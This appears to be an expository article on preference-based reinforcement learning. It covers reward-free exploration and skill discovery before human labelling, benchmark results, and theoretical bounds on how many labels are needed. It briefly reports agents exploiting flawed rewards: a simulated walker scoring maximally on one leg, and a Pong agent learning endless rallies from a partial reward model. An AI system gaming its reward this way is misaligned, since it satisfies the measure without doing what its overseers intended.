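# Reward-free pretraining before human preference feedback, and whether it reduces the labels needed

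## Preference-based reinforcement learning and the problem of the first queries

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent from judgements about which of two pieces of behaviour is better, instead of from a reward that a programmer has written in advance. A person watches two short clips of, say, a simulated robot, picks the better one, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. Because these answers are expensive, many methods begin with reward-free pretraining, in which the agent practises without task rewards or human labels. The hope is that the agent will then learn more from each answer and so need fewer of them.

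### Agents, rewards and comparisons

At each step, a reinforcement learning agent receives a state from its environment (for a walking robot, roughly the positions and velocities of its joints) and chooses an action, such as the forces to apply at those joints. Its policy is the rule that turns states into actions, now usually a neural network. In the ordinary setting, the environment also provides a reward, a number for how good that step was, and the agent tries to maximise the return, the sum of rewards over time. One run from a starting state is an episode, and the states and actions along it form a trajectory. Many algorithms also store past steps in a replay buffer so that the agent can learn from them repeatedly.

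For many tasks, nobody knows how to write a reward function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. Even a reward that looks right can produce the wrong behavior. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) trained a simulated two-legged walker on a benchmark's own reward, and it reached the maximum score by walking on one leg. When they replaced that reward with 200 human comparisons, it walked on both legs.

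Christiano and colleagues set the pattern that most later work follows. Their system has two networks, the policy and a reward model, and three processes that run side by side:

1. The policy acts in the environment, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to maximise the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The system cuts short segments out of the resulting trajectories, pairs them up, and sends the pairs to a person as queries.
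3. The reward model trains on all the answers so far.

The clips last one or two seconds. The labeller can choose either clip, call a tie, or answer "can't tell", in which case the system discards the pair.

The third process needs a rule that connects rewards, which nobody observes, to choices, which somebody does. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons that works much like Elo ratings in chess. Write R(σ) for the reward model's predicted return on a segment σ, that is, its predicted rewards summed over the segment's steps. The predicted probability that the labeller prefers segment 1 to segment 0 is then

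$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0) = \frac{e^{R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{R(\sigma^1)} + e^{R(\sigma^0)}}$$

Suppose the predicted returns are 3 and 1. Then the probability is 20.1 / (20.1 + 2.7), or about 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model to make the actual answers likely, by minimising the cross-entropy loss

$$L = -\big[\,y \log P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0) + (1-y)\log P(\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1)\,\big]$$

averaged over the labels, where y is 1 if the labeller chose segment 1, 0 if the labeller chose segment 0, and 0.5 for a tie. In the example, a labeller who agrees with the prediction produces a loss of 0.13 and one who disagrees produces 2.13, so surprising answers pull hardest on the network.

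The formula uses only the difference between the two returns, so returns of 103 and 101 would give the same 0.88. A single answer also doesn't show how large the gap is. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues point out that a reward of 10 against 11 produces the same label as 10 against 100. The model can learn the difference only from further pairs that happen to include rewards in between. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that preferences provide a few hundred bits per hour of human time, which is very little for a neural network to learn from.

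### Why the first queries teach so little

At the start of training, the policy network has random weights, and the robot mostly twitches and falls over. Lee and colleagues observe that such an agent covers little of the state space and behaves incoherently, so its queries are limited and probably hard for a person to judge. As a result, the methods need many samples and queries to make initial progress.

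The Cheetah is a simulated two-legged runner. According to *dm_control* (2020), the documentation of a widely used test suite, its reward at each step is its forward speed divided by 10 metres per second, capped at 1. Suppose two early clips of 50 steps show it moving forward at 0.10 and 0.08 metres per second. Their true returns are 0.5 and 0.4, and the Bradley-Terry probability of choosing the faster one is 0.52, barely above chance. Two later clips at 5 and 4 metres per second have returns of 25 and 20, and the probability is above 0.99. The speeds differ by the same proportion in both pairs, but a labeller who chooses according to this model can answer only the second query reliably.

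Even a correct answer to the first query would teach the reward model little. Each label changes the model's weights in proportion to the prediction error and to the difference in how the two clips' predicted returns respond to a change in the weights. If the clips pass through nearly the same states and actions, that difference is close to zero and the label barely changes the model. More labels on clips of twitching won't teach the model how much reward running should get, because none of the clips show running.

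People find such pairs difficult for more than one reason. In *CLARIFY*, Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025) stress that labellers struggle to state a clear preference between segments that look alike, which lowers label efficiency, the performance an agent gets from a given number of labels. In *DAPPER*, Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025) add that even clips that look quite different can be impossible to rank if both are equally far from what the person wants. Christiano and colleagues warned their contractors about such pairs, telling them to expect many ties on the pendulum task in which the pendulum had already fallen, and many "can't tells" in which it was off the screen. A "can't tell" takes the labeller's time without adding to the data.

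Kadokawa and colleagues argue that clips from a single policy stay similar throughout training, not just in the first batch, because each new policy is a small revision of the last. If so, a better starting point addresses only part of the problem.

### Two early answers

Christiano and colleagues accepted that their first queries would compare untrained behaviour. On their simulated robots, a quarter of all comparisons came from a randomly initialised policy, or about 175 in a run with 700 labels. In the Atari video games, it was 500 out of 5,500. With 700 labels, the method still nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight robotics tasks, and a one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 queries in under an hour of human time. On tasks like these, the first-query problem increases the number of labels needed but does not prevent learning.

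They also tested collecting all the labels at the beginning. The agent performed poorly because the reward model captured only part of the true reward, and the agent then maximised that part. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to very long rallies. Labels on early behaviour do not cover what the agent will do later, which limits how much better first queries can help on their own.

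Ibarz and colleagues started the agent from human play instead. An expert recorded three to nine episodes of each of nine Atari games, and the policy trained to imitate them. The first 500 labels, out of 6,800 in the full schedule, were collected after this training, on clips of the agent's own play. In *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, two games in which points are rare and hard to reach by chance, the agent made no progress from preferences alone but did once demonstrations were added. In *Q\*bert*, an agent with demonstrations and about 1,100 labels beat one with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

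This is good evidence that the agent's starting behaviour affects what it can learn from labels. It is weaker evidence for reward-free pretraining, because demonstrations both show the agent how to do the task and make its behaviour more varied, and the experiment cannot separate these effects. In most of the other games, demonstrations made no significant difference, and in the racing game *Enduro*, where the expert played rather badly, they made performance worse.

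Labellers who try to guide exploration through their answers can hinder it instead. Ibarz and colleagues found that their annotator favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. This was meant to encourage exploration, but the learned reward trapped the agent in repetitive, fruitless behaviour.

Demonstrations also require someone who can perform the task. This is hard with a simulated body that has a dozen motors, and *dm_control* notes that people cannot solve many continuous control tasks with standard input devices. Lee and colleagues similarly objected that good demonstrations are hard to obtain, and proposed letting the agent explore by itself before the first query.

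### Scripted teachers and the two test suites

Testing such a proposal with people is slow, since every method needs repeated runs at several label budgets. Most experiments replace the person with a scripted teacher, a program that uses the task's true reward to answer queries but hides that reward from the agent. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for preference-based methods, defines an ideal teacher that always prefers the segment with the larger total true reward. It also defines teachers that make errors. Researchers can also use the true reward to score the finished agent.

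An ideal scripted teacher can detect smaller differences between clips than a person can. Given the two Cheetah clips with returns of 0.5 and 0.4, it always picks the first, whereas a person would probably call a tie. Experiments with this teacher can therefore show whether pretraining makes early clips more informative, but not whether it makes them easier for a person to judge. In the robotics tasks of Christiano and colleagues, human labels ranged from half as efficient as scripted ones to equally efficient. The exception was the Ant task, where human labels did clearly better, apparently because the labellers had been asked to favour an upright robot.

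The tasks come mostly from two collections. *DeepMind Control Suite* (2018) introduced a set of simulated bodies with standardised rewards, including the Cheetah, the two-legged Walker and the one-legged Hopper. A later extension added the Quadruped, which has four legs and twelve motors. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 at every step and evaluation episodes last 1,000 steps, so scores run from 0 to 1,000. By the suite's own standard, scores below 800 are clearly suboptimal.

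*Meta-World* (2019) supplies 50 tasks for one simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer, pressing a button or putting a peg in a hole. Performance is usually measured by success rate. In *Meta-World+*, McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) found that the benchmark's maintainers had at some point replaced its reward functions without documenting the change. On the pick-and-place task, the old reward reaches about 1,200 per step, while the new one has a maximum of 10. A scripted teacher answers queries using whichever version is installed, so two studies of the same task may have used teachers with different preferences.

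The two suites also need very different numbers of labels. In *PEBBLE*, the label budgets were 400 to 1,400 for locomotion tasks and 2,500 to 50,000 for arm tasks. At 750 labels an hour, the rate Ibarz and colleagues assume for Atari, a person would take about two hours to give 1,400 labels and almost 67 hours to give 50,000.

### Labels and environment steps

Training requires labels, which take human time, and environment steps (the actions the agent takes in the simulator or on the robot), which take machine time. Reward-free pretraining uses extra environment steps in the hope of reducing the number of labels needed, so whether it is worthwhile depends on the relative cost of labels and steps.

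Simulation steps are cheap, but not free. Christiano and colleagues estimated in 2017 that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing, against about $36 for 5,000 labels at the US minimum wage, and concluded that reducing the number of labels further was already bringing diminishing returns. On a physical robot, each step takes real time, and some steps can break things. *UBP2* (2026) notes that collecting interactions for online learning can be impractical, particularly in high-risk environments. Its method still learns online but starts with no interactions collected in advance, a setup the paper describes as a more realistic test of feedback efficiency.

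Pretraining methods should therefore be judged by whether they reach the same performance with fewer labels, and by how many environment steps they use to do so. Many experiments measure only part of this. If an agent with pretraining scores higher than one without it when both receive 1,000 labels, the result doesn't show how many labels pretraining saved. Measuring that requires lowering the pretrained agent's label budget until the two scores match. The *B-Pref* benchmark makes this possible by testing each method at several budgets and dividing its return by that of an agent trained on the true reward.

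Comparisons also need to account for pretraining steps. An agent that explores before its first query has had more practice than one that doesn't, and this alone may explain part of its lead. Lee and colleagues include their 10,000 pretraining steps, about ten episodes, in every learning curve. Longer pretraining phases are harder to account for. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026), which pretrains before learning from a fixed set of preferences, reports that its agent overtakes the strongest rival after about an hour of fine-tuning, and reports pretraining separately as an amortised figure. Amortising is reasonable if one pretrained agent goes on to learn many tasks, but if a robot only needs to learn one, all of the pretraining counts towards that task.

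## How an agent is pretrained without rewards, and what this is meant to supply

In PEBBLE, Lee and colleagues let the agent spend its first 10,000 environment steps looking for unfamiliar states before they start asking for human preferences. Other methods pretrain for millions of steps and produce many different behaviours. The benefit depends on the reward the agent computes for itself during pretraining, and on which networks and data it keeps once labelling begins.

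### PEBBLE step by step

The method runs in a loop after one opening phase:

1. The agent explores. At every step it computes an intrinsic reward for the state it has reached, stores the step in the replay buffer, and trains its policy to earn more of this reward.
2. The teacher answers a batch of queries and the reward model trains on all the labels so far, as in the system of Christiano and colleagues.
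3. The system goes through the whole replay buffer and replaces the reward stored with each step by the reward model's current prediction.
4. The agent trains on the relabelled buffer while it collects new steps. After a fixed number of steps, the loop returns to the queries.

The agent learns with soft actor-critic, which trains a policy and a value function, a network that predicts the return that will follow from a given action in a given state. Soft actor-critic is off-policy, so it can learn from steps that earlier versions of the policy collected. But the reward model keeps changing, which leaves old steps with out-of-date rewards. To avoid this problem, Christiano and colleagues had used on-policy algorithms, which learn only from fresh steps but need far more environment steps.

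Relabelling lets PEBBLE keep its earlier data when the reward changes. Suppose the agent reached some state during exploration and stored an intrinsic reward of 0.6 with it. After the first labels, the reward model predicts -0.2 for that state, and after the next labels 0.1. PEBBLE overwrites the stored reward each time, so the value function always trains on rewards from the current reward model. The agent can therefore learn the task from exploration data it collected before anyone had specified the task.

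Relabelling works only if the reward for a stored step can be computed later, without returning to the environment. Pratticò, Novelli and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization*, object that this is often unrealistic, because in many tasks the agent gets meaningful feedback only when it reaches the goal. This objection does not apply to preference-based learning, because its reward model is a network that gives an output for any stored state and action.

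In the published pseudocode, the exploration phase passes on the replay buffer and the policy, but not the value function. This makes sense because the value function has learned to predict returns of intrinsic reward, which the task does not use.

The query schedule limits how many labels exploration can affect directly. On the Walker and Cheetah tasks with 1,400 labels, Lee and colleagues asked for labels in ten sessions of 140, one every 20,000 steps. Only the first session draws all its clips from the exploration phase, so about a tenth of the labels compare purely exploratory behaviour. On the robot arm tasks, each session had 64 or 128 queries out of a total of 2,500 to 50,000, so the share was only 0.3% to 2.6%. If exploration saves many labels, it must do so mainly by improving the first reward model and the starting policy, which then produce better clips for the later sessions.

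The first session also depends more on exploration than later ones do. Lee and colleagues usually sample a large batch of pairs and keep those whose predicted preference is closest to 50%, where the reward model is least certain. Before the first label, that uncertainty reflects only the model's random initial weights and cannot identify informative pairs, so any variety in the pairs has to come from what is already in the buffer.

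### Where the exploration reward comes from

PEBBLE's intrinsic reward comes from an estimate of state entropy, which measures how widely the visited states are spread. If $p(s)$ is the density with which the agent visits state $s$, the entropy is

$$H(s) = -\mathbb{E}\,[\log p(s)]$$

An agent that lies still visits only a few states, so the density $p$ is high at those states and the entropy of the state distribution is low. For a complicated robot, $p$ is unknown, but it can be estimated from the stored states, which are closer together where the density is high.

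Take one stored state $s_i$ out of $N$, and let $d_i$ be the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour. A ball of radius $d_i$ around $s_i$ has volume $c_q d_i^{\,q}$, where $q$ is the number of state variables and $c_q$ is a constant (2 on a line, $\pi$ in a plane). About $k$ of the $N$ states lie in this ball, so the density there is roughly their share divided by the volume:

$$\hat p(s_i) = \frac{k}{N c_q d_i^{\,q}}$$

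Putting this into the entropy formula and averaging over the stored states gives

$$\hat H = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \log\frac{N c_q d_i^{\,q}}{k} = \frac{q}{N}\sum_i \log d_i + \log\frac{N c_q}{k}$$

The full estimator adds a small correction that depends only on $k$. For a buffer of a given size, everything except the distances is constant, so the estimate rises exactly when the average log distance rises. Lee and colleagues therefore reward each state with its own term of the sum:

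$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t) = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^{k} \rVert$$

where $s_t^{k}$ is the $k$-th nearest stored state.

Suppose the state is a single number, $k$ is 1, and the buffer holds the states 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 2.0. The first three states are each 0.1 away from their nearest neighbour, so each gets a reward of log 0.1 = -2.30. The nearest neighbour of 2.0 is 1.8 away, so its reward is log 1.8 = 0.59, and the policy learns to go back towards 2.0. If the agent then reaches 1.95, the nearest neighbour is only 0.05 away and the reward is log 0.05 = -3.00. The rewards in a region fall as the agent visits more of it, until the agent gets more reward by going somewhere else.

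Pratticò and colleagues point out that a method can discover many states during pretraining and still end with a policy that stays in a small region. This can happen because the reward keeps changing. It matters less for PEBBLE's first queries, whose clips come from the buffer of stored experience, but it affects how good the policy is as a starting point.

The distances also depend on the units of the state variables. In the example, multiplying every state by 10 raises all four rewards by 2.30 and leaves their order unchanged. With two variables on different scales, changing the units of one can change the order. Suppose the only stored state has position 0 and joint speed 0. In one new state, the robot has moved 1 metre. In another, it has stayed put but a joint turns at 5 radians per second. The distances are 1 and 5, so the rewards are 0 and 1.61, and the agent prefers to spin the joint.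 If position is measured in centimetres instead, the first distance becomes 100 and its reward 4.61, so the agent prefers to move.

Lee and colleagues divide the intrinsic reward by a running estimate of its standard deviation. This keeps the reward's scale steady during training but does not change the balance between position and speed. APT, an earlier exploration method that uses the same kind of entropy estimate, measures distances between learned features of the states. The balance then depends on how the features were trained, and it is no easier to predict whether they emphasise differences a labeller would care about.

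### Learning a set of skills

Maximising state entropy produces one policy, trained only to keep finding new states. Skill discovery produces a policy with an extra input $z$, and each value of $z$ should give a different behaviour. One value might make a Cheetah run forwards and another make it do flips.

Most of these methods maximise the mutual information between the skill $Z$ and the states $S$ it leads to. This is the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, and it has two equivalent forms:

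$$I(S;Z) = H(Z) - H(Z\mid S) = H(S) - H(S\mid Z)$$

$H(Z\mid S)$ is the uncertainty about the skill that remains once the state is known. With two equally likely skills, $H(Z)$ is log 2, or about 0.69. If one skill always goes left and the other always goes right, the state identifies the active skill, so $H(Z\mid S)$ is 0 and the mutual information is 0.69. If both skills twitch in the same way, the state doesn't help identify the skill, and the mutual information is 0.

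Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, turned the form $H(Z) - H(Z\mid S)$ into a method called DIAYN. At the start of each episode, it picks a skill at random with equal probability $p(z)$, and the policy acts under that skill. A second network, the discriminator, learns to predict the skill from the current state. The policy's reward is

$$r = \log q(z\mid s) - \log p(z)$$

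where $q(z\mid s)$ is the probability that the discriminator gives to the correct skill. With 16 skills, $p(z)$ is 1/16. A state from which the discriminator identifies the skill with 90% confidence earns log(0.9 × 16) = 2.67, and a state that gives no clue earns 0. The policy also receives a bonus for random actions. A skill can be both random and recognisable only if it keeps well away from the states of the other skills, so the bonus pushes the skills apart.

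The discriminator receives states but not actions. Eysenbach and colleagues explain that an outside observer cannot tell how hard a robot arm is gripping a cup if the cup doesn't move. A person watching clips is also an outside observer, so this choice suits preference queries. Without any task reward, their simulated Cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, to flip and to fall over. Their four-legged Ant learned to jump and to walk along many curved paths, though never in a straight line.

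Skills can look very similar, however, because the discriminator needs only a small but reliable difference in posture to tell them apart. Laskin, Liu and colleagues (2022) also found in *CIC* that DIAYN's success depended on whether the simulator ends an episode when the robot falls. In a version of the Hopper task that does, DIAYN earned more true reward than a curiosity method, which seeks out states that are hard to predict. In the DeepMind Control version, which does not, DIAYN earned almost none. The best agent in the version that ends early was one that received a reward of 1 at every step. It learned to balance because staying upright made its episodes longer. Ending episodes at a fall therefore gives the agent some information about the task, so pretraining this way is not quite reward-free.

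*APS* (Liu and Abbeel, 2021) addresses the lack of exploration by using the form $H(S) - H(S\mid Z)$, which explicitly includes the spread of the states. For $H(S)$, it uses the nearest-neighbour reward, computed from distances between learned features $\phi(s)$. For $-H(S\mid Z)$, it makes the skill a vector $w$ of length 1 and adds the product $\phi(s)^\top w$, which is largest when the state's features point in the direction of the skill. The agent thus earns reward both for reaching unfamiliar states and for reaching the ones its current skill specifies.

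APS also learns successor features, which predict the discounted sum of the features $\phi$ that will follow an action. If a task's reward can be written as $\phi(s)^\top w$, then the value of an action is its successor features multiplied by $w$, so learning the task begins with finding the short vector $w$. Liu and Abbeel find it by linear regression on the true rewards of up to 40,000 steps, and then fine-tune the agent. Their main tests were on Atari games and provide no direct evidence about walking robots or robot arms. Preference-based learning has no true rewards for the regression, so labels would have to supply the equivalent information.

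CIC keeps the same form of the mutual information but applies it to transitions (pairs of successive states). Laskin and colleagues argue that earlier methods had too few distinct skills. DIAYN used 16 and APS a vector of 10 numbers, while CIC performed best with 64. To handle so many, CIC trains its features by contrastive learning, in which the networks must match each transition in a batch to the skill that produced it. The policy's reward is only the nearest-neighbour distance between these features, and the skill affects it indirectly, through the training of the features. In a test on the standing Quadruped, the policy collapsed when Laskin and colleagues removed the contrastive training, and also when they replaced the entropy reward with a reward for recognisable skills.

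| Method | Reward during pretraining | Skill input | How the original experiments chose a skill for a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAYN | How easily the discriminator recognises the skill | One of a fixed set | Took the skill with the highest true reward |
| APS | Distance to familiar states, plus agreement with the skill vector | Vector of 5 numbers (Atari) | Regression on true rewards, up to 40,000 steps |
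| CIC | Distance to familiar transitions | Vector of 64 numbers | Tried values from 0 to 1 over 4,000 rewarded steps |

All three need the true reward to choose a skill, and they cannot guarantee that a suitable one exists. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) cites an analysis which found that skills learned by maximising mutual information make good starting points but may not cover every possible behaviour.

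### What the later stages can use

A pretraining phase can produce at least five useful things. Each could save labels only if an agent without pretraining couldn't get the same benefit by taking more environment steps between labelling sessions. Otherwise, pretraining saves only machine time. Before the first label, extra steps usually can't provide the same benefit, because the agent has no reward to learn from and only makes more small, random movements.

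1. Varied clips to compare. These could save labels directly, since near-identical clips barely change the reward model. But variety helps only if some of it is relevant to the task. A thousand ways of lying on the ground would teach the reward model little about running.

2. Coherent behaviour that people can judge. With human labellers, this could also save labels, by reducing errors, ties and "can't tells". It is unclear, however, that entropy-seeking exploration supplies it: Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024), in *S-EPOA*, argue that policies trained this way often fail to produce clearly distinguishable behaviour, and pretrain skills for that reason.

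3. Stored experience to relabel. This mainly saves environment steps. Once the reward model exists, 10,000 relabelled steps let the policy improve sooner, but an agent could collect other steps instead. PEBBLE schedules its queries by environment steps, so an agent that improves sooner also shows better clips in its next session. Longer gaps between sessions could have much the same effect.

4. A starting policy and value function. A policy that can already balance needs fewer steps to learn to walk. Any saving in labels comes mostly through the clips it produces. A set of skills might do more, because the labels could pick out a skill before the reward model is accurate everywhere. With 16 skills, one representative clip of each and a labeller who makes no errors, a knockout contest would find the preferred skill in 15 comparisons. That works only if one of the skills is close to the desired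 behaviour. With 64 continuous numbers there is no short list to go through.

5. A representation or a dynamics model. A representation is a set of learned features, and it could save labels by leaving the reward model less to learn. If 10 features are enough to express the reward, the labels have to determine 10 weights, whereas PEBBLE's reward network has at least 65,000. If the features omit what the labeller cares about, no number of labels will recover it. Some methods go further, such as the forward-backward representations that *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) examines, which aim to prepare a policy for any reward in advance. A dynamics model predicts the next state from the current state and action, so the agent can practise on predictions. By itself this saves environment steps. It could save labels too if the system used it to find better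 clips to show.

Eysenbach and colleagues noted that interacting with the environment is often essentially free, while evaluating the reward takes human feedback, and suggested that pretrained skills might reduce the supervision needed. However, their fine-tuning experiments used the true reward, and they left the pretraining steps out of the learning curves on the assumption that these steps were free or shared among many tasks.

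### What happens when the true reward follows

*URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021) compares eight pretraining methods on the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark. In its twelve tasks, the Walker stands, walks, runs or flips; the Quadruped stands, walks, runs or jumps; and the Jaco robot arm reaches one of four positions. Each agent practises for up to 2 million steps without task rewards, then learns one task from that task's true reward for 100,000 steps. All the methods use the same learning algorithm and differ only in their intrinsic rewards. An agent scores 100% if it matches one trained on the true reward for 2 million steps.

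The best methods reached 40% to 70%. When the agents received joint positions and velocities, starting from random weights was competitive with most kinds of pretraining. Pretraining helped more when they learned from camera images, which suggests that part of its value lies in the representation. Most methods still scored 20% to 50% lower with images than with joint positions and velocities.

Results vary a lot between tasks, so an intrinsic reward that helps with one body may not help with another. After 100,000 steps of pretraining on states, the nearest-neighbour method APT scored 888 on Walker walking, compared with 748 without pretraining. On Quadruped walking it scored 173, compared with 229 without pretraining, but the standard errors are large enough that the difference could be chance. APS scored 664 on Quadruped walking.

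Longer pretraining did not reliably help either. The benchmark plots score against pretraining length for each combination of method type, robot and input type, and in 9 of the 18 curves the score stayed flat or fell. Skill methods did worst as a group. Laskin and colleagues suspected that these methods used too few skills for episodes that continue after a fall, so that the easiest skills to recognise were different ways of lying on the ground. On the state-based tasks, CIC, which has a larger skill vector, later scored 79% higher than APS and 18% higher than the next-best method.

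Changing what the agent kept from pretraining improved results much more. In *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels*, Rajeswar, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2022) argued that in most agents every pretrained part depends on the intrinsic reward, which disappears when the task begins. A dynamics model remains valid because the robot and the physics stay the same. On the image-based tasks, an agent with a dynamics model but no pretraining scored 28%. An existing method that pretrained the model scored 77%. Rajeswar and colleagues' full method, which also changed the exploration reward, fine-tuning and planning, scored 94%.

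Rajeswar and colleagues always kept the pretrained dynamics model and discarded the value function. They kept the policy for the Walker and Quadruped, which receive some reward for almost any movement, but discarded it for the arm, where a policy that had learned to move far from the start could carry the hand past the target. Eysenbach and colleagues had found that keeping the value function sped up learning, because the intrinsic reward of their best skill happened to be close to the task reward. Whether a pretrained value function helps seems to depend on how closely these two rewards match.

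More recent work keeps the same two phases. *The Laplacian Keyboard* (2026) defines the problem as a long period without rewards, followed by a much shorter one in which a reward function specifies the task. Pratticò and colleagues report broader coverage and better starting policies than standard methods, but only in simple navigation tasks with rare rewards, not in continuous control.

The benchmark measures how much pretraining speeds up learning once the reward is known. Its scores cannot be converted into labels saved, because no one answers queries during fine-tuning. The agent instead receives 100,000 exact rewards, one for every step, whereas 1,400 choices between two options carry at most 1,400 bits.

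The benchmark also leaves out some of the main ways in which pretraining could save labels. Before fine-tuning, the procedure empties the replay buffer and keeps only the network weights. This discards the varied clips that PEBBLE uses for its first queries and the stored experience that it relabels. And because the true reward is correct in every state, the agent loses nothing by having missed some states during pretraining. A reward model is likely to be wrong about states unlike any in its labelled clips, so broad coverage may matter more with a learned reward. A method could therefore do badly on this benchmark and still save labels, or do well by providing a good starting policy without saving any.

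CIC uses the first 4,000 steps of true reward to choose its skill, and the benchmark allows all its skill methods to do the same. They would lose this advantage in preference-based learning, where the agent would have to use some of its human labels to choose a skill.

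## What the theory proves about labels and reward-free exploration

A benchmark that reveals the true reward after pretraining cannot show how many labels pretraining saves. Since 2020, several papers have instead proved bounds on the number of human labels an agent needs to find a nearly optimal policy, and some of their algorithms explore before requesting any labels. The proofs cover simplified problems, usually with a finite number of states or a reward made up of a few known features. Many of them give separate bounds for labels and environment steps, which experiments rarely count separately.

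### How much one answer can teach

Suppose the reward of a clip is a single feature, such as the distance the robot covers, multiplied by an unknown weight θ. If two clips differ by $x$ in this feature, a labeller who follows the Bradley-Terry model chooses the clip with more of it with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta x})$. The Fisher information, a standard statistical measure, gives the amount that one answer reveals about θ:

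$$I(x) = p(1-p)\,x^2$$

After $n$ answers to such queries, the standard error of the best estimate of θ is about $1/\sqrt{nI}$. If θ is 1, the results are:

| Feature difference | Probability of choosing the better clip | Fisher information | Labels for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.0025 | 40,000 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.197 | 510 |
| 2.4 | 0.917 | 0.439 | 230 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.0045 | 22,000 |

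The most informative pairs of clips have a difference of about 2.4, at which the labeller makes a mistake about one time in twelve. The choice is almost random when the clips are too alike and nearly certain in advance when they are too far apart. In the second case, a labeller with a weight of 0.8 and one with a weight of 1.2 would both choose the better clip more than 99.9% of the time, so the label is little help in distinguishing the two weights.

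In the earlier Cheetah example, the returns of the two twitching clips differ by 0.1 and those of the two running clips differ by 5. A label on the running pair therefore gives an information of 0.166, about 67 times as much as a label on the twitching pair. But if one clip shows a motionless Cheetah and the other shows one at full speed, the returns differ by 50, and we learn practically nothing about θ from the answer except that it is positive. Exploration therefore helps a great deal when it replaces near-identical clips with moderately different ones, but stops helping once the clips are moderately different.

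With several features, large differences between clips can still be informative if they cancel out. If one clip shows a faster robot and the other a more upright one, the labeller may find it hard to choose, and the answer shows how much they value speed relative to posture. So it can make sense for PEBBLE to pick pairs with a predicted preference near 50%. With only one feature, those pairs would be identical clips, which carry no information.

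These results assume a labeller whose mistakes follow the Bradley-Terry model, so the figures do not apply directly to experiments with an ideal scripted teacher.

### REGIME: explore first, then ask for every label at once

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove how many labels are enough when all the exploration comes first. They call their algorithm REGIME and cite PEBBLE as a practical application of the same framework. In their setting, every episode lasts $H$ steps, and the agent knows neither the reward nor the dynamics of the environment. REGIME works as follows:

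1. The agent explores without rewards until it has a model of the dynamics that is accurate for every policy, on average over the states that the policy visits.
2. For any policy, this model predicts the average features of its trajectories. The algorithm picks the two policies whose average features differ most in directions that earlier pairs have not covered, and repeats this until it has $N$ pairs of policies.
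3. The agent runs both policies of each pair and records the trajectories.
4. People compare the trajectories in all $N$ pairs. They can work in parallel, because no query depends on the answer to another.
5. The algorithm fits the reward to the labels by maximum likelihood, which is the same as minimising the cross-entropy loss.
6. It plans with the learned dynamics and the learned reward, and returns the policy with the highest predicted return.

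REGIME tracks what earlier pairs have covered with a matrix Σ, which starts as a multiple of the identity matrix. Each pair with a feature difference $x$ adds $xx^\top$ to Σ, and a candidate pair scores $\sqrt{x^\top \Sigma^{-1} x}$. Suppose there are two features, speed and height, Σ starts as the identity, and the first nine pairs each differ by 1 in speed only. The speed entry of Σ is now 10 and the height entry is still 1. Another pair that differs by 1 in speed scores 0.32, while a pair that differs by 1 in height scores 1, so the algorithm chooses the second pair. Neither the matrix nor the score uses the reward, so the same trajectories can serve for many tasks.

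The proof needs three assumptions. The reward at each step must be a weighted sum of $d$ features that the algorithm knows in advance, with only the weights unknown. Labellers must follow the Bradley-Terry model when they compare whole trajectories. And some reward-free exploration method must exist that can deliver the model in step 1. The main theorem then states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the final policy's expected return is within ε of the best possible if the number of labels is at least of order

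$$N = \frac{\kappa^2 d^2}{\varepsilon^2}\cdot H^5\,B^2 R^4\,\log\frac{1}{\delta}$$

up to logarithmic factors. $B$ and $R$ limit the sizes of the weights and features, and κ measures how hard it is to infer returns from choices. Halving the permitted error ε multiplies the bound by 4. Doubling the length of an episode multiplies it by 32, and κ may grow as well.

The numbers of states $S$ and actions $A$ do not appear in the bound on labels. A larger environment takes longer to explore, but people only have to supply enough information to determine the reward weights.

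### How many labels this saves

Zhan and colleagues compare REGIME with an algorithm that requests a label every time it acts. Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, analyse an agent that keeps a set of policies that could still be the best, given what it knows about the reward and the dynamics. In each round, it runs two policies from this set whose comparison is especially uncertain, receives one label and updates its estimates. They bound the agent's regret, the total amount by which its policies fall short of the best one. Leaving out $H$ and smaller terms, the regret after $T$ rounds is at most of order

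$$\left(\kappa d + S\sqrt{Ad}\right)\sqrt{T}$$

Dividing by $T$ gives the average shortfall per round, which drops to ε once $T$ reaches the order of $(S^2Ad + \kappa^2d^2)/\varepsilon^2$. Since each round uses one label, this is also the number of labels. REGIME needs the same order of trajectory pairs, but people label only some of them:

$$N_{\text{Dueling RL}} \approx \frac{S^2Ad + \kappa^2d^2}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad N_{\text{REGIME}} \approx \frac{\kappa^2d^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

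The term $S^2Ad$ comes from learning the dynamics. It increases both the labels and the environment steps that the interleaved agent needs, but only the steps that REGIME needs.

How much this saves depends mostly on κ, which is the largest value that $1/[p(1-p)]$ can take. If no trajectory's return exceeds $r$, then

$$\kappa = 2 + e^{r} + e^{-r}$$

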